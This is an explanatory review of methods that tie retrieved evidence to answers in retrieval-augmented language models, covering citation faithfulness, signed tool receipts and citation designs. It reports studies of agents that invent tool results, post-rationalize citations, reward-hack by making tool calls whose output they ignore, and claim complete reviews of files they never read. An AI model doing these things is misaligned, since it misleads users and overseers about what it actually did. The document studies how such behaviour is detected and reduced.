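# Proof-of-use methods that tie retrieved evidence to generated answers in retrieval-augmented language models

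## Retrieved evidence, citations and the ways an answer can fail to use them

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model is given passages from a search engine or document store to help it answer a question. The passages supply facts that the model may have missed in training, and the answer usually cites them so that readers can trace a statement to its source. But the model can still answer from what it already knows, misstate what the search returned, or cite a passage that did not influence the answer. Proof-of-use methods are meant to tie the answer to the evidence. The name comes from a training method that Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) set out in *Proof-of-Use*. Older and simpler tools for the same purpose include logs of searches, checks on citations, and experiments that alter the passages to see whether the answer changes.

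### From question to cited answer

The term RAG dates from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which distinguished two kinds of memory. Parametric memory is the information a model can produce from its trained weights alone. Non-parametric memory is the external collection of documents. Its advantage is that people can inspect it and update the system's information by replacing documents.

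A simple RAG system makes a single pass from retrieval to answer. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) used a fairly typical one in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They split a document collection into passages of roughly 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and a keyword-based ranking function picked the top five for each question. The program numbered these passages and pasted them into the prompt with the question and instructions to answer only from the passages, end each sentence with exactly one citation, and reply "I don't know" if the passages were insufficient. The model then wrote the answer and citations together, as one piece of text. The citation numbers in such a system are therefore generated like the rest of the answer, and an ordinary RAG system keeps no record of which passages the model drew on.

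A search agent repeats the cycle and writes its own queries. The agent in *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a model prompted to reason first and then, if it lacks some knowledge, to write a query between two special markers. When the closing marker appears, the program halts the model, sends the query to a search engine and pastes the results into the running text. The model then continues reasoning, and may search again, until it writes a final answer or reaches its action limit. Developers call the query a tool call and the returned text a tool response. Agents that run many such rounds on hard questions are called deep research agents.

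*AgentIR* (2026) represents such a run as a sequence of turns (τ, a, o), for reasoning, action and observation. The model produces each new τ and a given everything that came before, including earlier search results, but it may still write exactly what it would have written without those results.

Many search agents learn to search through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, a reward function scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Jin and colleagues used an outcome-only reward, which depends on the final answer and ignores how the agent reached it. Their reward checks whether the text of the answer matches the reference answer. They report that agents trained this way get more questions right, with average relative gains over RAG baselines across seven question-answering datasets of 41% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 20%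 for a 3-billion-parameter model. But an agent earns the same reward whether it read the answer in a passage or remembered it.

### Where the answer and the evidence come apart

The crudest failure is reporting a tool result without having called the tool. *AgentAM* (2026) describes an agent for metal 3D printing that is supposed to consult a predictive model through a tool. When no tool was connected, the language model never reported the problem in 725 runs. In 80.4% of runs it wrote out a tool call as ordinary text, and in 17.5% it also made up a result, including a "spatter index" of 1.41 with a confidence interval.

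The software around the model can make this behaviour more likely. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, ran 13 agents on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. A model could write an action and a final answer in the same response, and because the harness (the program that runs the agent) gave priority to the final answer, the episode then ended before the action ran. Depending on the model, between 0 and 42.5% of runs reported tool results without any executed call, though a different harness would presumably give different figures. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) studies a variant in which models make a well-formed call, receive nothing usable, and state a value anyway.

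Even when a tool returns a real result, the model may misread it. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents working on Chinese law, lists misreading tool output as one of 27 kinds of error. It also shows that a correct final answer can follow a faulty run. On average, 37% of the runs that answered objective questions correctly contained at least one procedural error, a category that includes misread results, bad planning, forgotten context and wrong tool calls. A judge model (a language model that scores another model's output) flagged the errors, and the benchmark deliberately keeps hard questions, so the figure is no guide to everyday use.

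The model may also ignore the retrieved passages. This is hard to detect when the passages agree with the model's memory, so Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a fact throughout the passages with a false one and asked the question again. Most answers matched the edited passages, but some repeated the original value, which no longer appeared anywhere in the text the model received.

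*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) classifies the obvious citation errors. A model may cite a document that does not exist, which is fairly easy to spot. It may also misrepresent what a real document contains, or credit one document with a claim that comes from another. In all these cases the cited passage does not support the claim. A supported claim can still be false, since a model may accurately cite a document that is itself wrong.

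In the remaining failure, which is the hardest to detect, the answer is right and the cited passage supports it, but the model did not use the passage. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, in which the model answers without regard to the passages and then cites one that fits.

### Support and use

Wallat and colleagues illustrate the problem with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The model answers "Berlin" and cites two documents. Document 1 states that Berlin is the capital of Germany. Document 2 is about Berlin's nightlife, and citing it is wrong because it mentions the city without saying that it is the capital.

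The citation of document 1 is correct, but the model could have produced it in two ways. It may have taken "Berlin" from document 1, or it may have generated "Berlin" from its weights and then searched the passages for one containing the word to cite. Both processes produce the same sentence with the same citation, so neither a person nor an automatic checker can tell them apart from the question, passages and answer alone.

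This is why Wallat and colleagues define a faithful citation partly by its history. A citation that links a statement to a document is faithful if

1. the document is among those that the system retrieved,
2. the document supports the statement, and
3. the document causally affected the statement.

A passage supports a claim if a reader could infer the claim from it. The model used the passage if the passage causally influenced the model to make the claim. A citation is correct if the passage supports the claim, and faithful if the model also used the passage. An earlier paper, *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023), made nearly the same distinction using the terms "corroborative" and "contributive". Terminology still varies, and some metrics with "faithfulness" in their names measure only support.

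A model can also use a document that does not support what it writes. Wallat and colleagues include the case of a model that draws on a document while writing its answer and cites it for a statement the document does not contain.

The causal condition is the difficult one, and Wallat and colleagues concede that their definition is somewhat abstract. They offer two testable consequences. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or reach it by another route, such as a different document or its own memory. If someone adds irrelevant documents, the citation should not change unless the answer does. Both conditions are necessary, but neither is sufficient. The first is also hard to apply because it allows for another route. A model that read "Berlin" in document 1 but already knew it might still answer "Berlin" after the edit,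 and the unchanged answer would not show whether it had used the document the first time. Abbas and colleagues similarly describe separating what a model knew from what it used as the open problem.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) suggests how a model could cite a passage correctly without using it. The study traced the decision to add a citation inside one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and found that this decision depended heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the thing named in the question also appears in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most decisive influences. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing can run as a separate process alongside answering. They also argue that faithfulness can't be observed from inputs and outputs, so researchers must look inside the model. This is surely right for a single run, as the Berlin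 case shows. It is less clear for repeated runs, because an experimenter who changes the passages and watches the answer learns something about causes without looking inside the model.

### Tool-call hacking

Outcome-only rewards give an agent no direct reason to use what it finds. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents trained to answer correctly and found that none cited more faithfully than the model it started from. Ma and colleagues call the training problem tool-call hacking. The agent earns high reward by making well-formed tool calls and giving correct answers, but its reasoning and actions do not causally depend on what the tools return. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the designer's purpose.

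The usual reward allows this. Ma and colleagues write it as R = λF + (1 − λ)A, where F scores the format of the run, A scores the final answer, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Neither term refers to the content of a tool response. Reading the results raises the reward only when it improves the answer, which it doesn't do on questions the model can answer from memory.

Ma and colleagues describe two symptoms. The agent may fall back on a narrow or repetitive pattern of calls, for example by overusing a single tool, or its reasoning and answer may stay the same when the returned text changes meaningfully. Only the second symptom directly matches their definition. An agent might favour one tool because it is the best available and still read every result carefully, so a narrow pattern of calls is little more than a reason for suspicion.

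Amazon's developers encountered this problem in the search stage of training a general-purpose model, as described in *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Before training, they removed the roughly one quarter of questions that the model could answer with its tools switched off. They dropped a bonus for correctly formatted answers after the model learned to collect it by guessing without searching. They also gave positive reward only when at least two tool calls succeeded. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this condition verifies that the calls ran, but not that the answer depends on them. A model can still remember the answer, make two incidental searches and receive the reward. The developers look for such cases by inspecting runs, but the reward itself still does not exclude them.

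Retrieval tools are more exposed to this than calculators or code interpreters. Ma and colleagues argue that the output of a calculation often goes straight into the final answer, and that failures show up as wrong values or error messages. The model has to interpret a retrieved passage and combine it with other material, and the passage's influence on the final wording is hard to observe. Memory probably matters too, since a model is much more likely to have the capital of Germany in its weights than the product of two seven-digit numbers. The difference is one of degree, though. The 3D-printing agent readily invented numbers that it was supposed to get from a predictive model.

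### Why use matters when the answer is right

Whether the model used a passage may not matter to a reader who opens it and confirms that it supports the claim, but most readers may not check. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 paid participants put their own questions to a chatbot and rate their trust in its answers. Citations raised trust even when the links were random ones left over from other people's questions, although relevant links raised it more. Participants checked a citation for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10%. They had little at stake, and a lawyer preparing a case would presumably check more.

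Even the relevant citations in that experiment had played no part in the answers, because Ding and colleagues first got the text from ChatGPT and then searched the web for pages that matched it. Participants would not have known this from the answers. Khan and Bhuyan call the citation marker "a promise about provenance" because readers tend to take a cited source as the place the answer came from.

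Readers who check citations can also be misled, though less badly. When a model writes an answer first and then picks a passage because it agrees, the cited passage is certain to support the answer. If four of five retrieved passages contradicted the answer and the model cited the fifth, a reader who opened that passage would find confirmation and have no reason to look at the rest.

In practice, the more important reason is that the model can get other questions wrong. Van Dort and Heuss give the example of a medical system that recalls a drug interaction from training and then cites a document that happens to confirm it. The citation is correct as long as the model's memory is. Much of the point of retrieval is that a document can correct the model when medical advice changes, but a model that answers from memory will miss the correction.

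A model that answers from memory may still cite a passage. In Abbas and colleagues' experiment with passages edited to be false, the four models above 1.5 billion parameters attached citations to 89% to 100% of the claims they repeated from memory, about as often as to claims taken from the passages. None of the citations on claims from memory led to a passage containing the claimed value. The models' memory was the better source in this case, so relying on it might even have been good judgement. But a model that does the same when its memory is out of date will give a wrong answer with a citation attached.

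Proof-of-use methods try to establish whether a retrieval call ran, what it returned, which passages the answer cites, whether those passages support its claims, and whether the model used them. A log kept by the surrounding program, outside the model's control, can show that a call ran and what it returned. Fixed identifiers for the returned passages show what a citation points to. To establish support, a person or a classifier has to compare the claim with the passage. The finished text cannot show whether the model used a passage, so methods usually test this by changing or removing the passage and running the model again.

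## Recording tool calls so that invented results can be caught

An agent's own account of its work is weak evidence that the work happened. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files, and compared each final report with the record of tool calls. By their lenient standard, a file counted as touched if a tool had returned even one line that appeared in no other file. Agents still left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, and in 80.4% of the incomplete runs they either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file.

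Misreporting is also common in ordinary use. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37%. Of another 339 claims that agents retracted after users challenged them, about 69% overstated how well the task had gone, so invented tool results are only part of the problem.

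### How often agents invent tool results

Gurram measured the narrower case in which no tool ran. A run counts as fabricated if the logs show that the agent received no tool output but its final answer still asserts an action or result that it attributes to a tool. Empty answers, placeholders, statements of intent and refusals do not count. Under this rule, Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, the 42.5% mentioned earlier, followed by Gemini-2.0-Flash at 38.5%. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B had no fabricated runs. These rates are probably underestimates, because the rule missed about a third of the runs that a judge model flagged. The judge also flagged about 96% of the runs that the rule flagged.

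These models are older. The harness gives priority to the final answer, and this rule accounts for 462 of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model called no tool. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% through the model's native function-calling interface.

The main experiment used simulated tools, so Gurram also ran a pilot in which four OpenAI models attempted the same 80 tasks with simulated tools and with real ones, such as web search and a Python interpreter. The models gave confident answers without a successful tool call in 13.8% of simulated runs and 11.6% of real ones. The difference fell within the 10-percentage-point margin Gurram had set in advance, although GPT-4.1's rate was 8.8 points lower with real tools. The pilot used different tasks from the main experiment, so it doesn't confirm the rates found there, but it gives little reason to attribute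 them to the simulation.

Scoring only the final answer can miss invented tool results. Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 63.4% under a simple rule that matched words in its answers to the reference text, but only 5.6% when a program checked which calls had run and whether the reported values came from them.

Training a model to reason may make invention more common. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) built two tests of 296 questions each, all requiring a tool the model does not have. The model has no tools in the no-tool task and one irrelevant tool in the distractor-tool task, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both, the model should admit that the necessary tool is missing. A judge model counts the answers that invent a tool or misuse the irrelevant one.

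Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning to reason before calling tools. The model's failure rate rose from 34.8% to 90.2% on the no-tool task and from 54.7% to 100% on the distractor-tool task. When they repeated the training without reasoning, the rates rose only to 41.4% and 63.6%. Reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems, which involve no tools, also raised both rates.

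Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step is the factor most closely associated with the increase. This is plausible, but the version that reasoned also improved much more at the training task (its reward rose from 0.22 to 0.45, compared with 0.28 without reasoning), so training may have changed it more. The size of the effect also varies by model. Turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode raised its no-tool rate only from 5.1% to 8.8%.

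Telling the trained model not to use tools it had not been given lowered the no-tool rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of honest and dishonest answers lowered it to 55.8%, but the model's reward on the original tool task dropped from 0.45 to 0.34.

### Real calls that return nothing useful

An agent can also run a genuine query and draw a false conclusion from the result. Chethan (2026), in *The Semantic Training Gap*, describes an agent that was asked about defects at a factory's bonding station. It queried the database for a station called "BOND-1", but the station's identifier was S4, so the query returned no rows. The agent took this to mean "no failures recorded" and praised the station's quality, although the station had the highest rate of reported defects on the line that week.

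Chethan then put 72 routine questions to Qwen3-32B across six simulated industries. The model invented 31 identifiers (43%), and 27 of these led to empty results, which it misread as a lack of data or problems. It invented none when the tool accepted only values from a fixed list. This is nearly guaranteed, since a model that must choose from a list cannot make up an entry. Chethan expects that a plain list would have removed most of the errors without the more elaborate system around it.

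Clear error messages help too. Under a typical deployment prompt, *Fabrication After Tool Failure* found no dishonest answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported success but returned an unusable value, the rate of dishonest answers was as high as 45.3%, depending on the kind of failure. Making the model first write a line stating whether retrieval had succeeded cut the overall rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. However, the model writes that line itself, and the surrounding program can keep a better record.

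### What a signed receipt contains

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system called NabaOS that keeps such a record. The model can only request a tool call. The runtime (the program around the model) executes the call, writes a receipt, stores it in a ledger, and only then passes the output to the model along with the receipt's identifier. Each receipt contains

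- a unique identifier and the name of the tool,
- a hash of the input and a hash of the raw output,
- the number of results,
- selected facts from the output,
- the time of the call and how long it took, and
- a signature.

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a longer text. Changing even one character of the text gives a different hash, so a program can later use a stored hash to confirm that a copy of a tool's output matches the original.

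The runtime computes the signature with a standard function, HMAC-SHA256, and a secret key K:

signature = HMAC-SHA256(K, identifier | tool name | input hash | output hash | time)

The runtime checks a receipt by repeating the calculation and comparing the results. The model has no access to K, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a call that did not run.

Code specific to each tool extracts the facts by copying chosen fields from the structured output according to fixed rules. These fields might be senders and subject lines for an email search, or prices or dates for other tools. The checker later treats these facts as the truth about what the tool returned.

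Basu states that changing the result count would invalidate the signature, but in the printed formula the signed string includes neither the count nor the facts. Someone able to edit the ledger could therefore change a count from three to five and leave the signature valid. Adding both fields to the signed string would fix this. Alternatively, a checker with the raw output could confirm its hash and recount the results.

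### Comparing the answer with the ledger

The runtime gives the model the user's request, the raw output and the receipt identifiers. It also instructs the model to tag each factual claim with its supporting receipt and kind of evidence. Basu takes these kinds from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which classified sources of knowledge. The tags cover direct tool output, inferences, comparisons, reports from outside sources, statements that something is absent, and claims with no evidence.

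For direct claims, the checker compares numbers and values with the receipt. For inferences, it confirms only that the premises appear in the recorded facts. For claims of absence, it requires a result count of zero. For outside sources, it requires a record that the agent fetched the page. It marks claims without evidence as unverifiable.

The ledger holds exactly one receipt for every call in the session, so the checker can look for both fabricated and omitted calls. An identifier in the answer with no matching receipt indicates a fabricated call, and a receipt that the answer never mentions indicates an omitted one. However, an agent may have good reason to leave out a search that found nothing relevant.

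Suppose a user asks for messages from Alice. The runtime searches the mailbox, finds three, and stores receipt R1 with a result count of 3. The model writes "Alice sent you five emails", tags this as direct tool output and cites R1. The checker

1. finds R1 in the ledger, so the search did run,
2. recomputes the signature and gets a match, so the signed fields are intact, and
3. compares the claimed five with the recorded three and flags the sentence.

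If the model had cited a receipt R2 that did not exist, the first step would have failed. If it had written that Alice sent nothing, the count of three would have contradicted it. But "Alice sent three emails and seems worried" would pass as an inference as long as the emails exist, even if they don't sound worried.

The check for absence can approve a wrong answer too. In Chethan's factory, a receipt for the BOND-1 query would have recorded zero rows, so the checker would have accepted the claim that the query found no failures. Someone reviewing the receipt might not notice the wrong station, because the receipt stores only a hash of the input.

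### Detection rates, false alarms and cost

Basu tested the system on 1,800 agent answers in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Of these, 600 were clean and 1,200 contained a deliberate error, with 200 examples of each type of error.

| Error inserted into the answer | Evidence for the check | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| A tool call that never ran | Receipt identifiers | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | Result count | 91.3% |
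| A wrong value, such as a price or name | Extracted facts | 89.1% |
| A wrong number of results | Result count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a tool result | The model's tag and extracted facts | 82.3% |
| A source that the agent never fetched | Fetch records or a new request to the page | 78.4% |

Basu reports that the receipt system caught 91% of errors overall, raised false alarms on 4% of clean answers and added about 12 milliseconds per response. Asking the model twice and flagging differences caught 45% of errors, with 12% false alarms and a delay of 3 to 5 seconds. The receipt system takes longer, 200 to 500 milliseconds, when it fetches web pages again to check them.

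The overall figure of 91% matches the average across languages but not the average across the six error types, which is 87% even though the types are equally common. The system also misses some invented calls, which is odd because looking up an identifier should be exact. Presumably the difficulty is recognising which words in the answer refer to a call.

Basu acknowledges that real errors may be subtler than inserted ones. The system also depends on the model to tag its claims. Claude did this about 92% of the time and open-weight models about 85%. The checker treats an untagged answer as having no evidence.

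Results from a later system suggest that live text can be much harder to check than benchmark cases. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) checks claims of completed actions, such as having sent a message, against receipts for successful calls. It was right 93.2% of the time on a fixed benchmark of 250 cases. On 60 live runs, it caught 25 of 26 unsupported answers but also flagged 13 of the 34 good ones. A false-alarm rate of 38% would probably lead users to ignore the warnings.

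### Receipts and zero-knowledge proofs

Basu presents receipts as an alternative to zero-knowledge proofs of inference, which can show an outsider that a particular model computed a particular output without revealing private data such as the model's weights. Basu makes two main arguments against using these proofs in interactive agents.

One is speed, as Basu puts the time at minutes per query. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that one system, zkLLM, takes 388 seconds to prove a single inference by the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The argument is weaker now. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists published systems that take between about 0.02 and 0.9 seconds per token. At those rates, a 500-token answer would take between 10 seconds and seven and a half minutes, which is still slow compared with 12 milliseconds.

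The better argument is that these proofs verify only that a model ran as specified. A model can do that and still falsely write that Alice sent five emails, and the proof would be valid. Faster proofs would not change this. A proof would help someone who suspects that a provider has secretly substituted a cheaper model, which a receipt can't detect, so a system could use both.

### Who controls the record

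Anyone who holds the signing key can forge receipts. With HMAC, that includes everyone who can verify them, because the same key creates and checks signatures. Maxwell uses public-key signatures, which outsiders can check but not create, and keeps the signing key in a separate process from the agent. This protects the key from compromised agent code, but the agent must have no other route to its tools, because calls that bypass the process produce no receipt.

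*Notarized Agents* (2026) moves the signature to the service that receives the call. The service signs an encrypted receipt and submits it to a public log, so the agent's owner doesn't have to trust the agent's runtime. Every service has to cooperate, which seems a lot to ask of ordinary websites.

The record must also show the call that actually ran. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* that software between the model and the program can alter a command before it runs. In production sessions, Claude Code's Bash tool changed 12% of the shell calls that carried code, escape sequences or long text. A receipt based on what the model wrote would describe those calls incorrectly.

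### What a receipt proves

If the key is secure and the runtime records calls accurately, a receipt proves that a call returned certain content, but not that the content is true or complete. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave agents a file read that silently returned half the rows of a sales table. An agent added them up and reported revenue of $32,000, when the true total was $48,750. A receipt would match the agent's answer, because the agent had summed the rows it received.

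Kaynar and colleagues tried to catch such errors with a monitor that combined a stronger model with code for comparing answers to tool outputs. Across all the faults they tested, the monitor reduced the share of runs with wrong or unsupported answers from 17.3% to 10.8%. For truncated data, the share fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because these answers agreed with the record and the tool had reported no error.

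A receipt also does not prove that the model read free text correctly. Code can copy a sender or a price from a fixed field, but the important information in a search result is usually in a paragraph. The hash identifies the paragraph, but a person or an entailment model (a classifier that judges whether one text implies another) still has to decide whether it supports the claim. A judge model can do similar work on longer records. Yang, He and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the coding reports, the logs and a guide to common kinds of misreporting. It scored 93% on a measure that balances missed errors against false alarms, about 13 points higher than when they only asked it to find unfaithful claims. Unlike comparing two numbers, though, this method relies on a model's judgement.

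A receipt also doesn't prove that the answer depended on what the tool returned. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for recording what agents do, counts an output's effect on later reasoning as part of a tool call's history. Basu's receipt has no field for this effect, and the runtime couldn't fill one in because it has access only to the text that enters and leaves the model. Citing the receipt's identifier in the answer doesn't prove this dependence either, even when training rewards the model for citing such identifiers, as in Proof-of-Use. As in the Berlin example, a model can answer from memory and cite the receipt of a search that returned the same answer. That answer passes every check because the call is real, the signature is valid and the value matches.

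## How models are made to cite while they write

A receipt shows what text a search returned, but it does not connect that text to individual sentences of the answer. Citations make that connection, and systems may choose them before the model starts writing, while it is writing, or after it has finished. The timing matters because a passage the model receives after writing a sentence cannot have influenced that sentence. Some systems also require verbatim quotations, which software can match to the source.

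According to the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), 58% of methods that draw on external evidence retrieve it before the model writes, and 18% retrieve it afterwards. Most of the others receive the evidence as part of the task, for example as a set of articles to summarise. A system that retrieves evidence before writing can still choose which sources to cite after the answer is written.

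### Citations added after the answer

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, built a system that finds sources for text that a language model has already written. It works as follows:

1. A model reads the text and writes questions covering the points that need a source.
2. Google Search returns five pages for each question, and the program keeps the most relevant four-sentence excerpt.
3. The model decides whether the text and the excerpt imply the same answer to the question.
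4. If they disagree, the model edits the text to match the excerpt, changing as little as possible.
5. The program selects up to five excerpts as the sources for the whole text.

One worked example starts with the claim that a sleeper's nose switches between nostrils about every 45 minutes. The search finds an article that gives the interval as about two hours, and the model corrects the number.

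This design guarantees that the excerpts come from real pages, but not that they support the sentences they are attached to. The system edits a sentence only when it detects a disagreement, and an excerpt can fail to contradict a sentence without supporting it. Wallat and colleagues call citations added in a separate step unfaithful by design, meaning that the model did not use the cited source to write the sentence. That is right for the sentences RARR leaves unchanged but too strong for the ones it edits, since the "two hours" came from the article.

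Adding citations after an answer is written is simpler but gives poor results. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT answer ambiguous factual questions from memory, then attached the best match among 100 retrieved passages to each sentence. An entailment model judged that these passages fully supported 26.7% of sentences. When ChatGPT instead received five passages and cited them as it wrote, 73.6% of sentences were fully supported. The answers written from memory were nearly as accurate, containing 38.3% of the expected facts compared with 40.4%, so the two methods differed mainly in how well the citations supported the text.

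Even when a text has a known source, a later search often finds a different one. In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed the citation from 299 passages in computer science papers and asked models to find the cited paper. A 4-billion-parameter model found it 49.4% of the time, or 59.8% after training on the task, and the best model they tested reached 72.0%. They kept only passages for which at least one simple search found the right paper, which made the task easier. Some of the wrong choices may support the passage just as well, but they would not show a reader where the author got the claim.

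Commercial systems also add citations after writing. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a research product in which several agents search in parallel, and a separate "CitationAgent" then goes through the finished report and the documents to decide where citations belong. The system had the search results before it wrote the report, so they may well have shaped it. However, the report and documents that the CitationAgent works from do not show which passage led to which sentence.

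### Citations written with the answer

The most familiar method is to number the passages and tell the model to cite those numbers in its answer, as in the system that Khan and Bhuyan tested. Gao, Yen and colleagues used a similar prompt with two worked examples. Sampling four answers and keeping the one whose citations scored best for support raised the share of supported sentences from 73.6% to 84.8%. On a harder set of "how" and "why" questions, about half of the answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, lacked full support.

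Developers can also fine-tune a model to write the markers. *C²-Cite* (2026) takes this approach because prompting depends on how well the model follows the format instructions. Its training aims to tie each marker more closely to the content of the passage it cites. Other developers reward well-supported citations during reinforcement learning.

Neither prompting nor fine-tuning guarantees that citations are valid or that the cited passages support the claims. A model given five passages can cite a nonexistent seventh. Software can easily reject that number, but it can't determine from a valid number alone whether the passage supports the sentence. The marker also usually comes after the claim, so the model chooses the citation after writing the words it supports. In this respect, inline citation resembles adding citations to a finished answer, but one sentence at a time. The main difference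 is that the model had the passages available as it wrote, so a citation may be faithful, though this isn't guaranteed.

Cohere's *RAG Citations*, the documentation for a commercial model, describes both designs. The default "accurate" mode adds citations after the full answer, and the "fast" mode adds them inline. Cohere describes inline citations as appearing "at the exact moment the model uses a particular piece of external context". Inline placement doesn't establish this, because the position of a marker shows only where the model wrote it.

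In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared inline citation with adding citations after the answer is written, using four datasets and mostly Llama-3.1-8B. On the questions from Gao, Yen and colleagues' benchmark, the most advanced method for citing afterwards covered 75% of the reference sources, while its inline counterpart covered 37%. On a set of factual claims, inline citation scored 94% for correctness but covered only 27% of the sources, while citing afterwards scored 75% for correctness and covered 74%. Human raters judged every claim to be supported in 78% of the answers cited afterwards and 69% of those cited inline.

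The methods differ, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the earlier one. The advanced method retrieves evidence repeatedly and checks its citations, whereas Gao, Yen and colleagues only matched passages to an answer written from memory. The scores are also hard to interpret. Saxena and colleagues define correctness as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and they define recall in almost the same words as coverage. If recall were 27%, correctness could not exceed about 43%, so they must have calculated the 94% some other way.

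For high-stakes work such as medicine and law, Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after the answer is written. This is reasonable if readers only need a document that supports each claim. But none of their measures tests whether the model used the cited documents, and citations added afterwards would be little help to a lawyer who wants to know what an answer was based on.

### Selecting the evidence first

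Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, reverse the order. The model first copies out the relevant spans of the documents, which may be sentences or parts of sentences. It then sorts them into ordered groups, one for each sentence of the answer, and finally writes the sentences one at a time. If C is the group of spans for the next sentence, the model generates that sentence according to

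p(next sentence | previous sentences, C)

and C becomes the sentence's citation. Software searches for each span in the documents and discards any that it can't find. In a fine-tuned version, the program also restricts the model to exact copies.

Human raters compared a variant that plans and writes in a single step with ordinary inline citation. Both used Google's Gemini.

| Task | Method | Sentences fully supported | Time to check an answer |
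|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Select first | 94.4% | 35 seconds |
| Question answering | Inline | 87.6% | 59 seconds |
| Summarising several documents | Select first | 79.9% | 22 seconds |
| Summarising several documents | Inline | 89.3% | 47 seconds |

Checking was faster because the citations were much shorter. In question answering, the cited text averaged 48 tokens per sentence, compared with 2,153 for inline citations, which pointed to whole documents. Shorter citations also make it easier for a sentence to go beyond its evidence, which probably explains the lower support for summaries. Of 109 unsupported sentences, about 42% were partially supported, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence as the cited text or in an adjacent one.

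The model could pick up these details because its prompt contains the documents with the selected spans highlighted, cut off after the last highlight. A stricter system could remove everything except the spans, but the model would still have its parametric memory. The design therefore guarantees that each span exists and, when selection is a separate step, that the model chose it before writing. The sentence could still go beyond the span. It could also not depend on the span at all, since the model could select one that agrees with what it already knows.

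When the model chooses evidence before writing, that evidence can shape the answer, which is impossible if citations are added afterwards. This takes several calls to the model instead of one. *RecaLLM* (2026) builds a similar step into the model's reasoning, letting the model decide when to copy a passage word for word before continuing. Its developers made training examples by having GPT-5.2 rewrite another model's reasoning to include such quotations, so in those examples, at least, the reasoning came before the quotations.

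### Quotations that software can match

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early system built from a 280-billion-parameter model. GopherCite writes a claim, then the title of a document, then a quotation from it, with special punctuation marking off each part. Once the model starts the quotation, the program allows only continuations that appear word for word in the retrieved document. Without this restriction, the model copied quotations exactly about 75% of the time after brief fine-tuning.

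A model can quote a source accurately and still choose the wrong passage. Human raters judged GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported 80% of the time on a set of factual questions and 67% on questions that called for explanations. Menick and colleagues also found that the system could select misleading evidence even from authoritative sources.

GopherCite also writes the answer before the quotation. Menick and colleagues express this as

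P(answer, evidence | question, documents) = P(answer | question, documents) × P(evidence | answer, question, documents)

The last term means that the model chooses a quotation based on an answer it has already written, which is the order that post-rationalization requires. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that they make no attempt to guarantee that the evidence reflects the reason for the claim.

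Newer models still have difficulty copying text exactly. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to reproduce specified passages from contracts, scientific articles and code, as well as random strings. Three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters got 51.9% exactly right on average, and the much stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 56.0% on contracts. Models sometimes substituted a plausible word or character in the middle, and sometimes stopped too early or too late. Stopping one sentence early counts as a failure in this test, which means many of the failed outputs would still be genuine quotations.

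Forcing the models to copy from the source did not help on average. A rule that allowed only continuations found in the document left the three models at 51.6%, because it could not determine where the requested passage should begin and end. Zhang and colleagues raised the figure to 70.3% by training a small add-on to determine when to start and stop copying.

A system can avoid the copying problem by having software insert the quotation. The software developer Simon Willison credits Matt Yeung with describing this pattern under the name Deterministic Quoting. Anthropic's *Citations* documentation describes a current version, a feature of its Claude models. The software splits each document into sentences, and the model writes its answer with citations in a standard internal format. The software then converts each citation into the cited text and its location in the document, which for a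 plain text file is a range of characters.

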